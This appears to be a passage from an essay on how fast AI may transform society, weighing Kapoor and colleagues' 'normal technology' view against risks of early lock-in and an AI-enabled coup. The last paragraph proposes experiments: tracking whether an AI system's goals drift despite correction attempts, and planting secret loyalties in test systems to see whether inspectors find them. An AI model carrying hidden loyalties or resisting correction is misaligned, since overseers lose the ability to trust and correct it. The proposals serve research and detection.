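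*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) reports that many heads of AI companies believe superintelligence will overcome the obstacles that usually slow a technology down. Some of them predict a century of progress in the next few years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, which suggests that people will have time to carry out those reforms.

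Lock-in could happen early even if adoption is slow. Hospitals, courts and companies might take decades to reorganise, but a coup needs only one organisation to move fast. An AI-enforced constitution, by contrast, would require machines throughout a country's police, courts and armed forces, which are the kinds of institutions that Kapoor and colleagues expect to change slowly. Their view is therefore a better reason to doubt that anyone will soon fix a whole society's rules than to doubt that someone could soon seize power.

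The faster timetable would look more likely if AI systems ran AI research without waiting for human decisions and each generation took less time to develop than the last. The evidence would be stronger if factories and power stations also multiplied at a similar rate, because settling the galaxy requires physical industry as well as software. The slower timetable would look more likely if AI kept improving for years while armies, courts and companies changed only gradually, or if a shortage of chips held back AI research.

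Researchers could also test whether a choice would last. They could train an AI system on new tasks for years and compare its goals with those of a stored copy of the original. If the goals kept drifting despite attempts to correct them, that would strengthen the case of the sceptics who expect our influence to fade. They could also plant secret loyalties in test systems and ask inspectors to find them. If the inspectors usually failed, rival powers would have less reason to trust an AI-enforced treaty, and a coup would be a greater concern for everyone.
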